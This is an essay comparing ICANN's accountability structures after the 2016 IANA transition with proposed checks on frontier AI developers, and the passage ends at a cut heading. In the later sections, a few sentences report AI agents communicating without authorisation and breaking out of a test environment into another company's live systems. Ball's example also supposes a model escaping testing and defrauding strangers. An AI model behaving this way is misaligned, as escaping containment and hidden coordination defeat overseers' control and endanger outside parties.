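# Accountability for critical AI infrastructure without a government backstop: lessons from the internet's root

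## How the internet's root left US oversight, and what oversight AI has

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names and numbers. It was founded in 1998, after the US government called for a private body to take over work previously done by government contractors. ICANN did the most sensitive part of that work under a contract with the US Department of Commerce until the contract lapsed on 1 October 2016. Since then, the federal government has had no special power to step in if ICANN goes wrong (a "backstop"), and ICANN's own community has held the powers to check it.

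AI companies pose a similar problem, though it arose differently. A few companies train the most capable models, a few more supply the chips and data centres, and no US agency has the job of stopping any of them. Some of the checks people now propose for these companies, such as outside reviewers and boards that outsiders can remove, resemble those ICANN has been subject to for ten years.

### The root zone and the IANA functions

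Every device on the internet needs a numerical address, and the domain name system turns names such as example.org into those addresses. A computer looking for example.org asks the servers that run .org, which it finds through the root zone, a file listing the servers for every top-level domain (.org, .com, .de and so on). A top-level domain dropped from the root zone soon becomes unreachable for most of the world.

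Looking after that file is one of three record-keeping jobs called the IANA functions, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, a small group of engineers around Jon Postel at the University of Southern California who used to do them. The second is handing out large blocks of IP addresses to the five regional registries, which pass them on to network operators. The third is keeping the registers of protocol numbers, the agreed codes that let software from different makers work together.

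Until 2016, if a university that ran a small country's domain wanted to hand it to a new national registry, the change had to go through the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that held the contract with ICANN. NTIA (2014) described its role in a set of slides. ICANN first reviewed the request, then sent NTIA a report on the handover, a certificate that it had followed its own policies, and a recommendation to go ahead. NTIA checked that the papers were complete and gave ICANN permission to proceed. ICANN then sent NTIA a digitally signed message naming the servers to remove from the root zone file and the servers to add. NTIA checked the message against a standard list and authorised Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone and also runs .com, to make the edit. Verisign ran technical checks, published a new version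 of the file and notified ICANN and NTIA. Anyone looking up a name under that country's domain would then reach the new registry's servers.

### What the contract let NTIA do

NTIA called this work clerical and described its involvement as "judgment free with regards to content". In November 2014 it received 47 requests to change the root zone, 30 to change the associated contact details, and 22 to create or reassign a top-level domain, and it answered all of them within a day. Rosenzweig (2021), in *The IANA Transition at Five*, wrote that the agency used its power of review infrequently. He is a lawyer who had testified to the Senate as a sceptic of the handover, so he had no obvious reason to play down what the United States was giving up.

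NTIA's stronger power was that every few years, when the contract expired, it could decline to renew and give the work to someone else. Kehl (2015), *Statement of Danielle L. Kehl*, given as testimony to a House subcommittee, described this as the backstop that kept ICANN within its mandate. A paper attached to the testimony, which Kehl wrote with the law professor David Post, explained how it worked. ICANN had no statutory authority over anyone. Registries paid it fees and followed its policies because its decisions determined what went into the root zone, and without the IANA contract they would have had little reason to continue.

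NTIA could also carry out the threat. Verisign held the root zone under a separate agreement and changed it only at NTIA's direction, so NTIA could have hired a new contractor and told Verisign to ignore the old one without users noticing. NTIA's other agreements with ICANN gave it no such power. If NTIA had ended them, ICANN could have carried on anyway, and the internet might have ended up with two competing roots. Post and Kehl compared ending those agreements to a nuclear option, which everyone knew NTIA would use only in the direst circumstances.

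All of this rested on NTIA's ordinary power, as a federal agency, to buy services. Congress had never given it authority over the domain name system.

NTIA and ICANN signed IANA contracts in 2001, 2003, 2006 and 2012. By Post and Kehl's count, NTIA put the work out to tender only once in fifteen years, and they concede that nobody can say how often the possibility of a tender changed ICANN's behaviour.

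Accounts of that tender differ on the order of events. ICANN was about to add hundreds of new top-level domains, and several current and former board members had ties to companies that stood to profit. Post and Kehl wrote that NTIA reopened the contract in November 2011 because of loopholes in ICANN's conflict-of-interest policy, then cancelled the tender after ICANN revised the policy. By their account, the threat of losing the contract led ICANN to make the change.

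NTIA's notices give a different sequence. The old contract was running out anyway, and after two public consultations NTIA had added requirements to the new one, including a company-wide conflict-of-interest policy and a separation between making policy and carrying it out. It invited bids on 10 November 2011, then cancelled the tender because no bid met the requirements, and promised to reissue it. Intellectual Property Watch's *US Government Scuttles Plan To Share Control Of The Internet* (2012) dates the cancellation to 10 March 2012 and reports that ICANN asked for a debriefing. The ICANN announcement that Post and Kehl cite for the revised policy is from May, two months later. On 2 July NTIA awarded ICANN the contract, with the new requirements, for three years with two optional two-year extensions, according to NTIA's *Commerce Department Awards Contract for Management of Key Internet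 Functions to ICANN* (2012).

NTIA rejected ICANN, and ICANN came back on stricter terms. This is better evidence that NTIA had leverage than the account in which the agency backed off once ICANN had moved. But it is a single case, and NTIA never hired anyone else.

### The handover, 2014 to 2016

The United States had described its role as temporary since 1998. Other governments disliked that role, and some wanted a United Nations body to take over. In 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures about US National Security Agency surveillance made the role harder to defend, even though they had nothing to do with ICANN. That October the heads of ICANN, the Internet Engineering Task Force (which writes the internet's technical standards) and the regional address registries jointly called for the IANA functions to become global sooner.

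On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it intended to hand over its role and asked ICANN to convene the people affected and develop a plan. The plan needed broad community support and had to strengthen the "multistakeholder" model, in which companies, engineers, users and governments make policy together. It also had to keep the domain name system secure and stable, satisfy the organisations that used the IANA services, and keep the internet open. NTIA said it would reject any plan that replaced it with a government-led or intergovernmental body.

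The announcement surprised most of the people who would have to carry it out, according to Drazek, Carter and colleagues, seven participants in the process who looked back on it in 2022. They had few objections to the technical side, and the groups that already dealt with protocol numbers, addresses and names each drafted their own part of the plan. But they worried that ICANN's board would no longer answer to anyone outside the organization. At ICANN's meeting in London that summer, every interest group in the body responsible for generic domain names signed a joint statement demanding accountability reforms, which they had never done before. That demand led to a cross-community working group on accountability.

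The working group checked its ideas against 38 "stress tests", imagined crises such as insolvency, a hostile law or a board that ignored its community. One concerned a 2009 agreement in which ICANN had promised the US government regular outside reviews. ICANN could cancel that agreement at any time, so the group had the reviews written into ICANN's bylaws.

The work ran a year past the original deadline of September 2015. ICANN delivered the plan in March 2016 and NTIA accepted it on 9 June. In a 90-day trial that ended in early July, ICANN and Verisign ran the old system for editing the root zone alongside a new one that left NTIA out, to check that the two produced identical files.

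Nobody ran a comparable trial of the accountability powers. Rosenzweig had asked the Senate for one before the government committed itself irrevocably, because he feared that the new community body would prove a "paper tiger". NTIA thought a trial unnecessary. In its *Q and A on IANA Stewardship Transition* (2016), NTIA described the powers as tools of last resort, said that it did not expect the community to need them in the next several years, and hoped that nobody would ever use them. That hope is reasonable for emergency powers, but it meant that the US government gave up a power it had used at least once in exchange for several that had never been used.

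The last resistance came from politicians. Senator Ted Cruz argued that the plan would hand the internet to governments such as Russia, China and Iran. On 28 September 2016 the attorneys general of Arizona, Texas, Oklahoma and Nevada sued to stop it. Courthouse News reported their claim that an unsupervised ICANN "could simply shut down '.gov,'" and cut the public off from state websites. NTIA and ICANN had already confirmed in writing that nobody could change .gov or .mil without the US government's approval. Two days after the states sued, George Hanks, a federal judge in Galveston, refused them an emergency order (UPI, 2016). The contract expired at midnight that night, and Managing IP's *Domain name system transitions to private sector* dates the end of US oversight to 1 October.

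The government lost two things that day, its power to approve root zone changes and its contract with ICANN. The IANA Stewardship Transition Coordination Group (2015), which assembled the technical plan, pointed out that ICANN would still be legally based in California, and so would remain subject to American courts and the state's charity law. Verisign now maintains the root zone under a contract with ICANN. Under the old arrangement, NTIA's threat to replace ICANN had depended on Verisign taking its orders from someone other than ICANN.

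### The Empowered Community

The Empowered Community inherited the job of restraining ICANN's board. The bylaws define it as "a nonprofit association formed under the laws of the State of California" (quoted in ICANN, 2016). Because it is a legal person, it can go to court, which a committee inside ICANN could not easily have done.

ICANN's Empowered Community has five members, which the bylaws call Decisional Participants. The Address Supporting Organization represents the regional address registries, and the Country Code Names Supporting Organization represents the registries of national domains such as .de. The Generic Names Supporting Organization covers .com, .org and similar domains, and includes registries, registrars, businesses and noncommercial users. The At-Large Advisory Committee represents individual internet users. The Governmental Advisory Committee represents governments,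 and cannot take part when the dispute concerns the board's handling of the committee's advice.

The people who represent these five bodies have no discretion. They pass on notices and count decisions as their institutions direct, according to BTW Media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member*. Someone with a complaint has to petition one of the five under that body's own rules, and even if that body agrees, most contested actions need the support of several.

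The Empowered Community is ICANN's sole designator, which under California nonprofit law gives it alone the right to appoint and remove ICANN's directors. The working group's earlier draft would have gone further by making it ICANN's sole member, roughly the equivalent of a shareholder. Commenters objected that California law gives members of a nonprofit rights that bylaws cannot take away, including the right to vote to dissolve the corporation, and that a body with such rights might do unforeseen damage. BTW Media's *ICANN's Articles Without Members* describes the designator's power as substantial but indirect. Directors owe their duties to ICANN and take no instructions from the bodies that nominated them, and the Empowered Community's other powers rest on the bylaws.

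The working group protected those bylaw powers by making the central ones Fundamental Bylaws, which ICANN cannot amend unless the Empowered Community approves. Drazek and colleagues list nine powers. The Empowered Community can:

- reject ICANN's budgets, the budget for the IANA functions, and ICANN's operating and strategic plans;
- reject changes to ordinary bylaws;
- approve or refuse changes to Fundamental Bylaws and to the articles of incorporation, and sales of ICANN's assets;
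- appoint directors and remove individual ones, apart from the president;
- recall the whole board;
- reject governance decisions at Public Technical Identifiers, the ICANN affiliate that now carries out the IANA functions;
- make the board look again when it rejects the results of a review of the IANA functions, including a proposal to separate them from ICANN;
- start a request for reconsideration, a mediation or an Independent Review Process, which is arbitration by outside panelists on whether ICANN broke its own rules;
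- inspect ICANN's records and demand an investigation.

Each of the Empowered Community's powers has its own threshold of support, and the more drastic powers have higher thresholds. In September 2022, Drazek and colleagues wrote that the community had never been worried enough to use any of them, apart from routine appointments of directors, which formally pass through it. They credited the design, which they had helped to build, and one of them worked for Verisign. The powers could have gone unused because the board behaves well for fear of removal, or because the community could never gather the votes.

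### What oversight AI companies have had

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Compute providers supply the hardware those models run on. Some, chiefly Nvidia, make chips, and others, such as Microsoft and Amazon, own data centres and rent out the capacity. Google is both a frontier developer and a compute provider.

In July 2023 the White House secured voluntary safety commitments from leading AI developers. That October President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act to impose reporting duties. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the government and share their safety test results, and anyone assembling a very large computing cluster had to report its location and size. The order gave no agency the power to halt a training run or block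 a release.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which required agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy. One institution survived, a testing centre in the Commerce Department, which once held ICANN's contract. In June 2025 the department renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers let it test their models by agreement, and a company that dislikes the findings can release the model anyway.

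As of December 2026, Congress has passed no law that binds frontier developers on safety. Export controls bind chipmakers, but they restrict which foreign buyers may have advanced chips and do not limit what American customers train on them.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated the developers' voluntary commitments against six requirements drawn from political theory and judged that they failed four, including accountability. He gives the example of May 2025, when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous capabilities, in ways that outside observers described as a weakening. No external body was in a position to object or demand a justification. Rost grants that companies have delayed or restricted releases based on their own tests. But he finds no institution that can compel a frontier developer to change,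 delay or withdraw a release, and notes that even California's new law on frontier AI deals with reporting. The ratings are one analyst's judgment, and another might rate some of them higher, but the lack of any power to compel is more a matter of fact.

Before 2016, ICANN's whole role depended on a single government contract that came up for renewal every few years. No AI company has ever been in that position. Federal agencies buy AI services, but a developer that loses such a contract loses revenue and goes on training models for everyone else. The root zone was also a single file kept by a government contractor, whereas several rival AI developers each own their models outright, so a government has nothing comparable to take back and award to another bidder. ICANN's community was replacing an existing backstop, and NTIA could hold on to the contract until the replacement satisfied it.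 Anyone designing checks for AI companies has no such backstop to copy and lacks NTIA's bargaining position.

### Telling a real check from a nominal one

ICANN and the AI companies both have many checks on paper. The most useful way to sort them is by what happened when somebody tried to use one.

A check is real if someone outside management has used it, or credibly threatened to, and a decision changed and stayed changed as a result. NTIA's handling of the 2012 contract qualifies, because ICANN did not get the work on the terms it first offered and signed a contract with stricter ones. A check is nominal if it exists on paper but, when someone tried it, management blocked or ignored it or later reversed the result. A check is untested if nobody has tried it, so whether it would hold is unknown. On the evidence up to 2022, the Empowered Community's powers to reject and remove were untested.

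Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a test that helps with the sorting. They put it to AI companies that say they are under control, and ask for four things:

- a named person who owns the decision and can be asked about it afterwards;
- the date on which the arrangement took effect or will do so;
- a number that an outsider can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
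- a stop that someone has used, or has tested while independent observers watched, or else an admission that neither has happened.

An answer that lacks any of these does not count. They call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They caution that many stops may mean either an alert supervisor or a careless company, and they think the best single figure is how many decisions changed before anyone had to stop anything.

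The test is hardest to apply to powers that work by being feared. Post and Kehl compared NTIA's option to rebid the contract to the sword of Damocles, which works without falling, and a strict reading of the test would miss that effect. But an unused power can just as easily be useless. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of the milder ones for years but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Fear of a power is therefore evidence that it works only where someone can point to a decision the fear changed.

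They also found that, by October 2026, several leading AI laboratories had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. As far as the four could see, none had yet said who outside the company can stop anything it does.

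## Four views on whether private checks can replace a government backstop

All sides agree that ICANN has kept the root running since the United States gave up its contract. They disagree about whether the checks created in 2016 contributed to that, and about what follows for AI companies. Some ICANN veterans hold that a community with legal powers can do a state's job. A second group thinks those powers count for little without a public enforcer to back them. A third rejects the comparison because AI has no equivalent of the root, and a fourth would let private bodies oversee AI companies under an arrangement secured by law. Few people fit neatly into one camp, and even ICANN's warmest admirers don't offer it as a template.

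### Community powers in place of the state

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, took part in the disputes over ICANN from its early days. His *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025) is the fullest case for ICANN's independence. Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever* quotes his view that governing the internet's registries through non-state bodies "now seems clearly preferable to the alternatives".

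Interviewed in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us* (Hendrix, 2025), Mueller argued that digital infrastructure crosses borders, while governments are too nationalistic and militarised to build a joint regulator for it. He added that states cause many of the problems people want them to solve, and that public regulators have the same problems of monopoly power and imbalance as private ones. If he is right, a government backstop would not be neutral, because the government running it would also have rivals to outmanoeuvre and people to watch.

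Mueller's best evidence comes from 2022, when Ukraine's government responded to Russia's full-scale invasion by asking ICANN to revoke Russia's national domains and shut down the root servers located there. Drazek, Mueller and five colleagues recount that ICANN refused on 2 March, saying that it applies its policies neutrally and has no authority to impose sanctions. Opponents of the handover had warned that Russia and China would use an unsupervised ICANN for their own purposes, but this request targeted Russia and came from a country the United States was arming.

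Brazil and several other governments had also wanted ICANN freed from American law altogether, by a grant of immunity or by moving its headquarters abroad. The working group that considered this closed in June 2018 without adopting the proposal, and supporters filed a minority report. Rosenzweig, who had feared in 2016 that authoritarian governments would gain from their seat in the Empowered Community, took part in that group. By 2021 he saw "precious little evidence" of excessive foreign influence.

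On the technical side, Drazek and colleagues point to the replacement of the root's master key. Computers can check digital signatures on answers from the domain name system, and the chain of signatures starts from a single key at the root. ICANN planned to change that key for the first time on 11 October 2017, and a mistake could have cut many users off. When measurements raised doubts about whether network operators were ready, people outside ICANN objected, and ICANN postponed the change to 11 October 2018, when it went through safely.

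This is good evidence that an independent ICANN can be competent and can resist pressure from governments. It is weaker evidence that the community could stop a board determined to do something harmful. Verisign ran the root zone both before and after 2016, so the root's stability mainly shows that removing NTIA did no damage. ICANN refused Ukraine's request without any prompting from the Empowered Community. On the key, ICANN changed course in response to an argument, when it had no money at stake in pressing on.

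Drazek and colleagues would answer that the formal powers work without anyone using them. Three of the five Decisional Participants are enough to challenge a board decision through reconsideration or arbitration, and the directors know this, so they avoid decisions that would provoke a challenge. Drazek and colleagues also infer that if no participant has called for action, none believed that the board had broken its mission or bylaws. That does not follow, because a participant may believe the board is in the wrong and still decide that a challenge would take too much money or effort, or expect the others not to join.

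Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford, defends ICANN more modestly in *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, published in early 2026 on CircleID, an internet industry site. He has a stake in the subject as a trustee of the Internet Society and a member of the committee that nominates some of ICANN's directors. He calls the system imperfect but says it works "to a large extent". He credits its founders with seeing that recurring fees on domain names could pay for open meetings and for training newcomers to take part. For AI, he would keep only the sharing of power with people outside governments and large companies. He argues that ICANN included civil society from the beginning and that AI governance has not.

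Mueller himself has doubts about applying the ICANN model to AI. He told Hendrix that purely private multistakeholder bodies do not seem able to impose hard regulation, and that he did not know where a better balance between markets and regulators would come from. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he rejects "AI" as a useful name for a thing to be governed, and in *It's just distributed computing* he describes it as a varied set of machine learning applications that run on a worldwide computing system. If he is right, an ICANN for AI would have no single thing to manage. Still, ICANN gives him confidence that people can invent institutions outside the state, and he suggests trying several kinds for AI, including industry self-regulation.

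### Nominal powers without a public enforcer

Rosenzweig reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same five years. He thinks ICANN has become steadily less answerable to the people its decisions affect, though he concedes that the root is stable and that ICANN's failures have been commercial. He disclosed that his consulting firm has clients with an interest in the domain name system and that he once did work for Verisign through a third party.

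His clearest example is the price of .com names. In 2012 the Commerce Department made Verisign freeze its wholesale price. In January 2020 ICANN asked for comments on a contract that would let Verisign raise that price by 7 percent a year in four of the next six years. More than 9,000 people and organisations replied, and over 98 percent were opposed, although some were domain-name speculators who stood to lose money. On 26 March ICANN's staff delivered a summary of the comments, and the next day the chief executive announced that he would sign. ICANN said it left the regulation of Verisign's prices to the US government, but the government had publicly said it expected ICANN to protect the public's interest in them.

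Rosenzweig blames the Empowered Community's lack of response on its design. It needs agreement among groups with interests as different as those of governments, trademark owners and ordinary users, so groups that profit from inaction have a strong incentive to block agreement. The participants are mostly part-time volunteers who depend on ICANN's staff, whom they are supposed to oversee, for administrative and technical support. In his interview with Hendrix, Mueller similarly concedes that taking part takes time and money, so specialists and businesses end up doing most of it.

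Rosenzweig overstates part of the case by writing as if every group had to agree, when most challenges need the support of three of the five participants. The community also had no power to veto the .com contract, because none of its nine powers lets it reject a contract with a registry, so the episode does not show that it lacked the will to use a veto. It could only have asked the board to reconsider, or gone to arbitration and argued that the contract broke the bylaws. The episode is better evidence that the community's powers are narrow. They cover ICANN's own constitution and budget, but not the contracts through which ICANN affects the price of a domain name.

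Sophia Bekele comes to a harsher view from personal experience. She founded DotConnectAfrica, which sought the right to run .africa, won an arbitration against ICANN, and then failed to get its evidence before a trial court. She has an obvious interest in showing that the system failed her, and it also gives her a close knowledge of how the system treats a complainant. In CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, written in reply to Mok, she argues that ICANN's arbitration regularly leaves the winners with nothing. Anyone designing oversight for AI, she says, should start from that record. She wants:

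- a forum that can examine what staff did as well as what the board decided;
- safeguards against procedural rules that keep a case out of court;
- a public record of evidence that survives even when a case is closed;
- a voice in writing the rules for the countries of the Global South.

Mok answered on 7 March 2026 that she had misread him. He accepted her examples as true and said that on his most cynical days he would not object to calling civil society's role at ICANN decorative. But he said he had never held up ICANN as a model for AI and that it could not be one. Bekele replied five days later by quoting a LinkedIn post of Mok's from July 2024 that called ICANN "another potential model". Those words came from a Washington Post op-ed published that month by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Mok's post was presumably passing them along. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to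 ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) reported on the op-ed.

So the two agree that ICANN is no template for AI, but differ over how harshly to judge it. Altman, who runs an AI company, did propose ICANN as a model, but he seems to have moved on to other models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that when he called in July 2026 for a US-led international forum to govern the laboratories, he pointed to aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency, all of which have government backing.

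### Why ICANN may not carry over

The exchange between Mok and Bekele began with an article by Chris McElroy, who runs a marketing agency and admits to a grudge against ICANN. *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, published on CircleID, consists mostly of his questions. One of them starts from the fact that ICANN manages a root that must be unique, whereas AI has no root.

In reply to McElroy, Mok argues partly from history that ICANN came out of a lucky combination of time, place and people. The internet was just becoming commercial, the US government wanted to give away the job of running its core, and the engineers who had built it were available and trusted. People also wanted a single worldwide internet, whereas hardly anyone wants a single worldwide AI. Even governments that worry about the internet splitting along national lines are proud to build their own AI.

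The table sets ICANN beside the two kinds of AI company.

| | ICANN | Frontier developers | Compute providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many | One, by technical necessity | Several, in competition | A few chipmakers and several cloud companies |
| Purpose | Nonprofit with a narrow technical mission | Mostly investor-owned, with general-purpose products | Investor-owned, selling hardware and capacity |
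| Who depends on it | Registries, registrars and standards bodies that ICANN can list by name | Customers, and a wider public that nobody has defined | Mostly businesses, including the developers |
| Harm from a bad decision | So far commercial, and usually reversible | Possibly physical, possibly irreversible | Mostly indirect, through what customers run |
| Ways round it | Alternative roots that few people use | Rival models, and open models that anyone can copy | Rival suppliers, smuggling, and ordinary computers for smaller models |

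Each difference in the table affects what a check could do. If a reviewer makes ICANN wait a year, no competitor takes its place, but an AI developer that alone accepts a binding stop may lose its lead without reducing the danger, because other developers carry on. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the central difficulty is that each company can slow itself but not the others.

A narrow mission also gives an outside panel a standard to apply. Arbitrators can judge whether ICANN broke its articles or bylaws because those documents state what ICANN is for and what it must not do. A company whose purpose is to build the most capable general-purpose system it can and sell it for almost any use has no comparable standard unless it writes one for itself.

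Another problem is deciding who would hold the powers. ICANN could give them to five bodies because its customers had already organised themselves. An empowered community for AI would have to represent office workers, hospital patients and victims of fraud committed with a model they had never used. Some of these people cannot know they have an interest until after they are harmed.

Whether a mistake can be undone may matter most. If ICANN makes a mistake in the root zone file, Verisign can publish a corrected version, and a business that loses a domain unfairly can in principle get it back or receive money instead. Even arbitration that takes years offers some remedy in such cases, though a poor one. But once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall the copies. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that such decisions can be controlled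 only if someone can act beforehand. In an example they give of late recognition, engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised communication among AI agents in May 2026, but the company understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

AI's lack of a single root also has an advantage. Mark Datysgeld, commenting on McElroy's article in February 2026, observed that a single root makes capture feasible. Whoever controls ICANN controls something everyone needs, but if a company captured the rules for one AI model, people would copy, retrain and run others. He thought the useful question was where the chokepoints are and whether anyone can get around them. He suggested three candidates: the supply of computing power, the platforms that distribute AI products, and the rules that businesses must follow.

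### Whether computing power is the nearest thing to a root

Of Datysgeld's candidates, computing power looks most like the root. A developer needs a very large number of advanced chips to train a frontier model, much as a registry needs its entry in the root zone. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, concedes that chips are physical, scarce and extremely hard to make, so a government can see and count them in a way that it cannot with software. The size of developers' computing deals also shows this dependence. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

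But those contracts bind the suppliers as well. A cloud company that has committed to building data centres for one customer would lose a great deal by cutting that customer off. ICANN also takes fees from registries, but it has to consider thousands of .com speculators and charities, and it has no single client on that scale. There is also no single supplier whose refusal would settle the matter, as omission from the root zone does.

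Ball also distrusts compute as a tool for domestic oversight. He argues that US export controls on chips began as a narrow restriction and, after smuggling and legal workarounds, grew within about two years into an attempt to regulate large data centres around the world. Using chips to police misuse at home would require a built-in way to inspect what they compute, which he calls a government-mandated security hole at best and a back door for surveillance at worst. He does support offering data centres faster federal permits in exchange for meeting strict cybersecurity rules.

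Datysgeld's own doubt concerns models that already exist. A consumer graphics card with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory can run open models that do a wide range of legal and illegal work, he wrote, and copies of them sit on hard drives all over the world. Governments can decide who operates at scale through official channels, but they cannot take away the abilities these copies already provide. He accepted that rules on who operates officially may favour the largest firms.

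Compute providers resemble the internet's root only in their control over the training and mass deployment of the newest models. They have little control over released models that run on ordinary computers. For the newest models, they come closer to ICANN's position than any developer does, because they can deny a developer something it cannot do without. But they are businesses with an interest in saying yes to developers, and no community holds them accountable, which weakens them as a check.

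### Private oversight with law behind it

Ball wants to use private institutions without relying on companies to police themselves. He starts with an existing check, tort law, which lets people sue a company whose wrongdoing causes harm. He thinks it suits many AI harms but not those that customers cause by misusing a model. Nobody sues the telephone company over a fraud committed by phone, and intelligence has even more uses than a telephone. He fears that judges and juries with no expertise would otherwise write the first real standards for AI, one odd case at a time.

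He therefore proposes an exchange:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses several private standards bodies with technical skill and independence from the industry.
2. A developer may choose one of these bodies, which certifies that the developer meets its published safety and security standards and audits it every year.
3. While the certificate lasts, nobody can sue the developer in tort over harm that customers cause by misusing its models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
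4. The private body can withdraw a developer's protection, and the commission can revoke the private body's licence if it was negligent.

If the commission revokes a licence, every developer under that body loses protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Ball intends this to deter careful companies from choosing the most lenient certifier, since a careless fellow client could cause that certifier to lose its licence. He allows for softer versions, such as protection that ends above $500 million in property damage. He also admits that it will be hard to find staff who understand frontier AI and have no financial tie to it. Much of the idea comes from *Regulatory Markets*, a paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Ball notes that Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies the system would cover.

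Ball's plan begins with a statute, and private bodies then carry out most of the work. Nobody in it can halt a training run, and the worst penalty for a developer is losing the safe harbour, which lets people sue it again. Ball deliberately leaves companies liable for what their own models do, such as escaping a testing environment and defrauding strangers. For accidents of this type, the safe harbour therefore gives developers no added reason to sign up, and ordinary negligence law has to provide the deterrent. This gap became more visible in July 2026, when agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and reached another company's live systems.

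Rosenbacke and colleagues put the steps in the reverse order. For now they ask only for publication, because a single laboratory can do it without a rival's consent or a new law. The laboratory would name the person responsible for each consequential decision and record any challenge made beforehand. It would publish a map of who can stop what, and who can override them. It would also report how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, along with a rule on what must be finished before the next step begins.

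The next proposal is a contract that would place a supervisory team inside each laboratory. A pooled fund would pay the team, so that no company pays the people who watch it. Concerns would go to a senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. At the top, someone who does not report to the chief executive could stop a short list of actions: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. To avoid putting early signers at a disadvantage, this power would take effect only after an agreed number of laboratories had joined.

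A statute comes last, with licences, mandatory reports and penalties. The four think it indispensable because a contract binds only those who sign it and is weakest when it is most needed. A laboratory facing a stop that would set its work back years could withdraw, restructure, or move the work somewhere the contract does not apply. Until there is a law, they want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make supervision a condition of doing business.

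Their precedent is American banking. When the country had no central bank, New York's banks policed one another through their shared clearing house. If a member was rumoured to be in trouble, the clearing house inspected it, published the results, and could suspend or expel it if it did not pass. The example is encouraging because these private checks came before government supervision, but the clearing house could penalise a bank by removing it from a system it relied on. A laboratory that leaves a voluntary contract faces no comparable loss unless cloud providers and investors act together. Three of the four also disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

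### Points on which the views part

The oldest disagreement is over whether unused powers deter. Drazek and colleagues say that the prospect of a community challenge "cast a long shadow" over the board's refusal to allow the sale of .org in 2020. Rosenzweig credits the refusal to a letter from California's attorney general. The board faced both threats at once, so this case can't show which one mattered. A decision that the board dropped when only the Empowered Community could have blocked it would settle the question, but neither side names one. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude from research on regulation that a warning carries little weight with people who know that an order will never follow. This applies to AI companies as much as to ICANN.

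Separately, lawyers and practitioners disagreed about whether the powers bind in October 2025, in the comments on CircleID's *The Public Interest and the Root*. Joanna Kulesza, a law professor who volunteers at ICANN, had written there that people harmed by its decisions get only internal review, and she asked for a tribunal that could order remedies. John Curran, who heads the North American address registry, replied that the Empowered Community can remove directors and reject budgets, and that California law backs it. Karl Auerbach, a California lawyer and former ICANN director, was unpersuaded. He thinks outsiders can replace a board, within limits, but have little or no power to overturn its decisions.

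Some of Auerbach's objections are that a membership with only one member is odd. These are mistaken, because the community is a designator, not a member. Curran made the same error. Auerbach's main point still holds, because the power to reverse a particular decision depends only on the bylaws and the board's willingness to honour them. Bekele says her own victory came to nothing because of this weakness. Ball's scheme avoids the problem in one respect, since a developer that loses its certificate loses its legal protection whether or not its board agrees.

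The camps also differ on who should be able to use a check. At ICANN, only the five participants can invoke the community's vetoes, though an aggrieved applicant can bring an arbitration alone, which Bekele says costs millions of dollars. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give the power to stop to a professional supervisor. Under Ball's proposal, people harmed by a customer's misuse could no longer sue a certified developer for ordinary negligence. He doubts that they would lose much, because most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement and victims receive only about half of the money awarded. Still, a lawsuit is one of the few checks on an AI company that an ordinary person can start without anyone's permission.

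Auerbach points out that competing roots work technically and that people have stayed with ICANN's because it is run extremely well. This suggests that ICANN also behaves well because it fears that users or governments might one day leave. Leaving ICANN's root would be slow and disruptive, though, while an AI customer can change supplier within days. Easy exit disciplines a company that overcharges or sells a poor product, but it doesn't protect bystanders harmed by someone else's model. It can also weaken a safety check, because customers who dislike a supervised model's restrictions can switch to an unsupervised one.

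Mueller's own history of ICANN complicates his conclusion about whether a state must stand in reserve. He told Hendrix that ICANN avoided real accountability for years. It delayed elections to its board and reduced the number of elected seats. When voters chose critics, including Auerbach, the other directors shut them out, and ICANN then abolished the elections. Auerbach needed an 18-month lawsuit to see ICANN's ledgers, even though he was a sitting director. Reform came only when the US government made it a condition of giving up its role, and Mueller praises the government for doing so. So even on the most favourable reading, the community has its powers because a state insisted on them before it left.

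Mok asks why people worry so much about holding AI developers responsible and so little about governments and their militaries. He argues that public policy in the United States has become a means of corporate capture. If he is right, a government backstop would fail for a different reason than ICANN's community powers might, because the government would be able to act but unwilling to.

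## The power to remove directors and chief executives

Most of the Empowered Community's powers depend on ICANN honouring its own bylaws. The power to remove directors has firmer legal backing, because California law lets a sole designator dismiss the directors it appoints. Once the community has followed the procedure and given notice, the removal takes effect without board approval. A foundation at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic now hold similar powers. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, but he returned to the job five days later.

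### ICANN's three procedures

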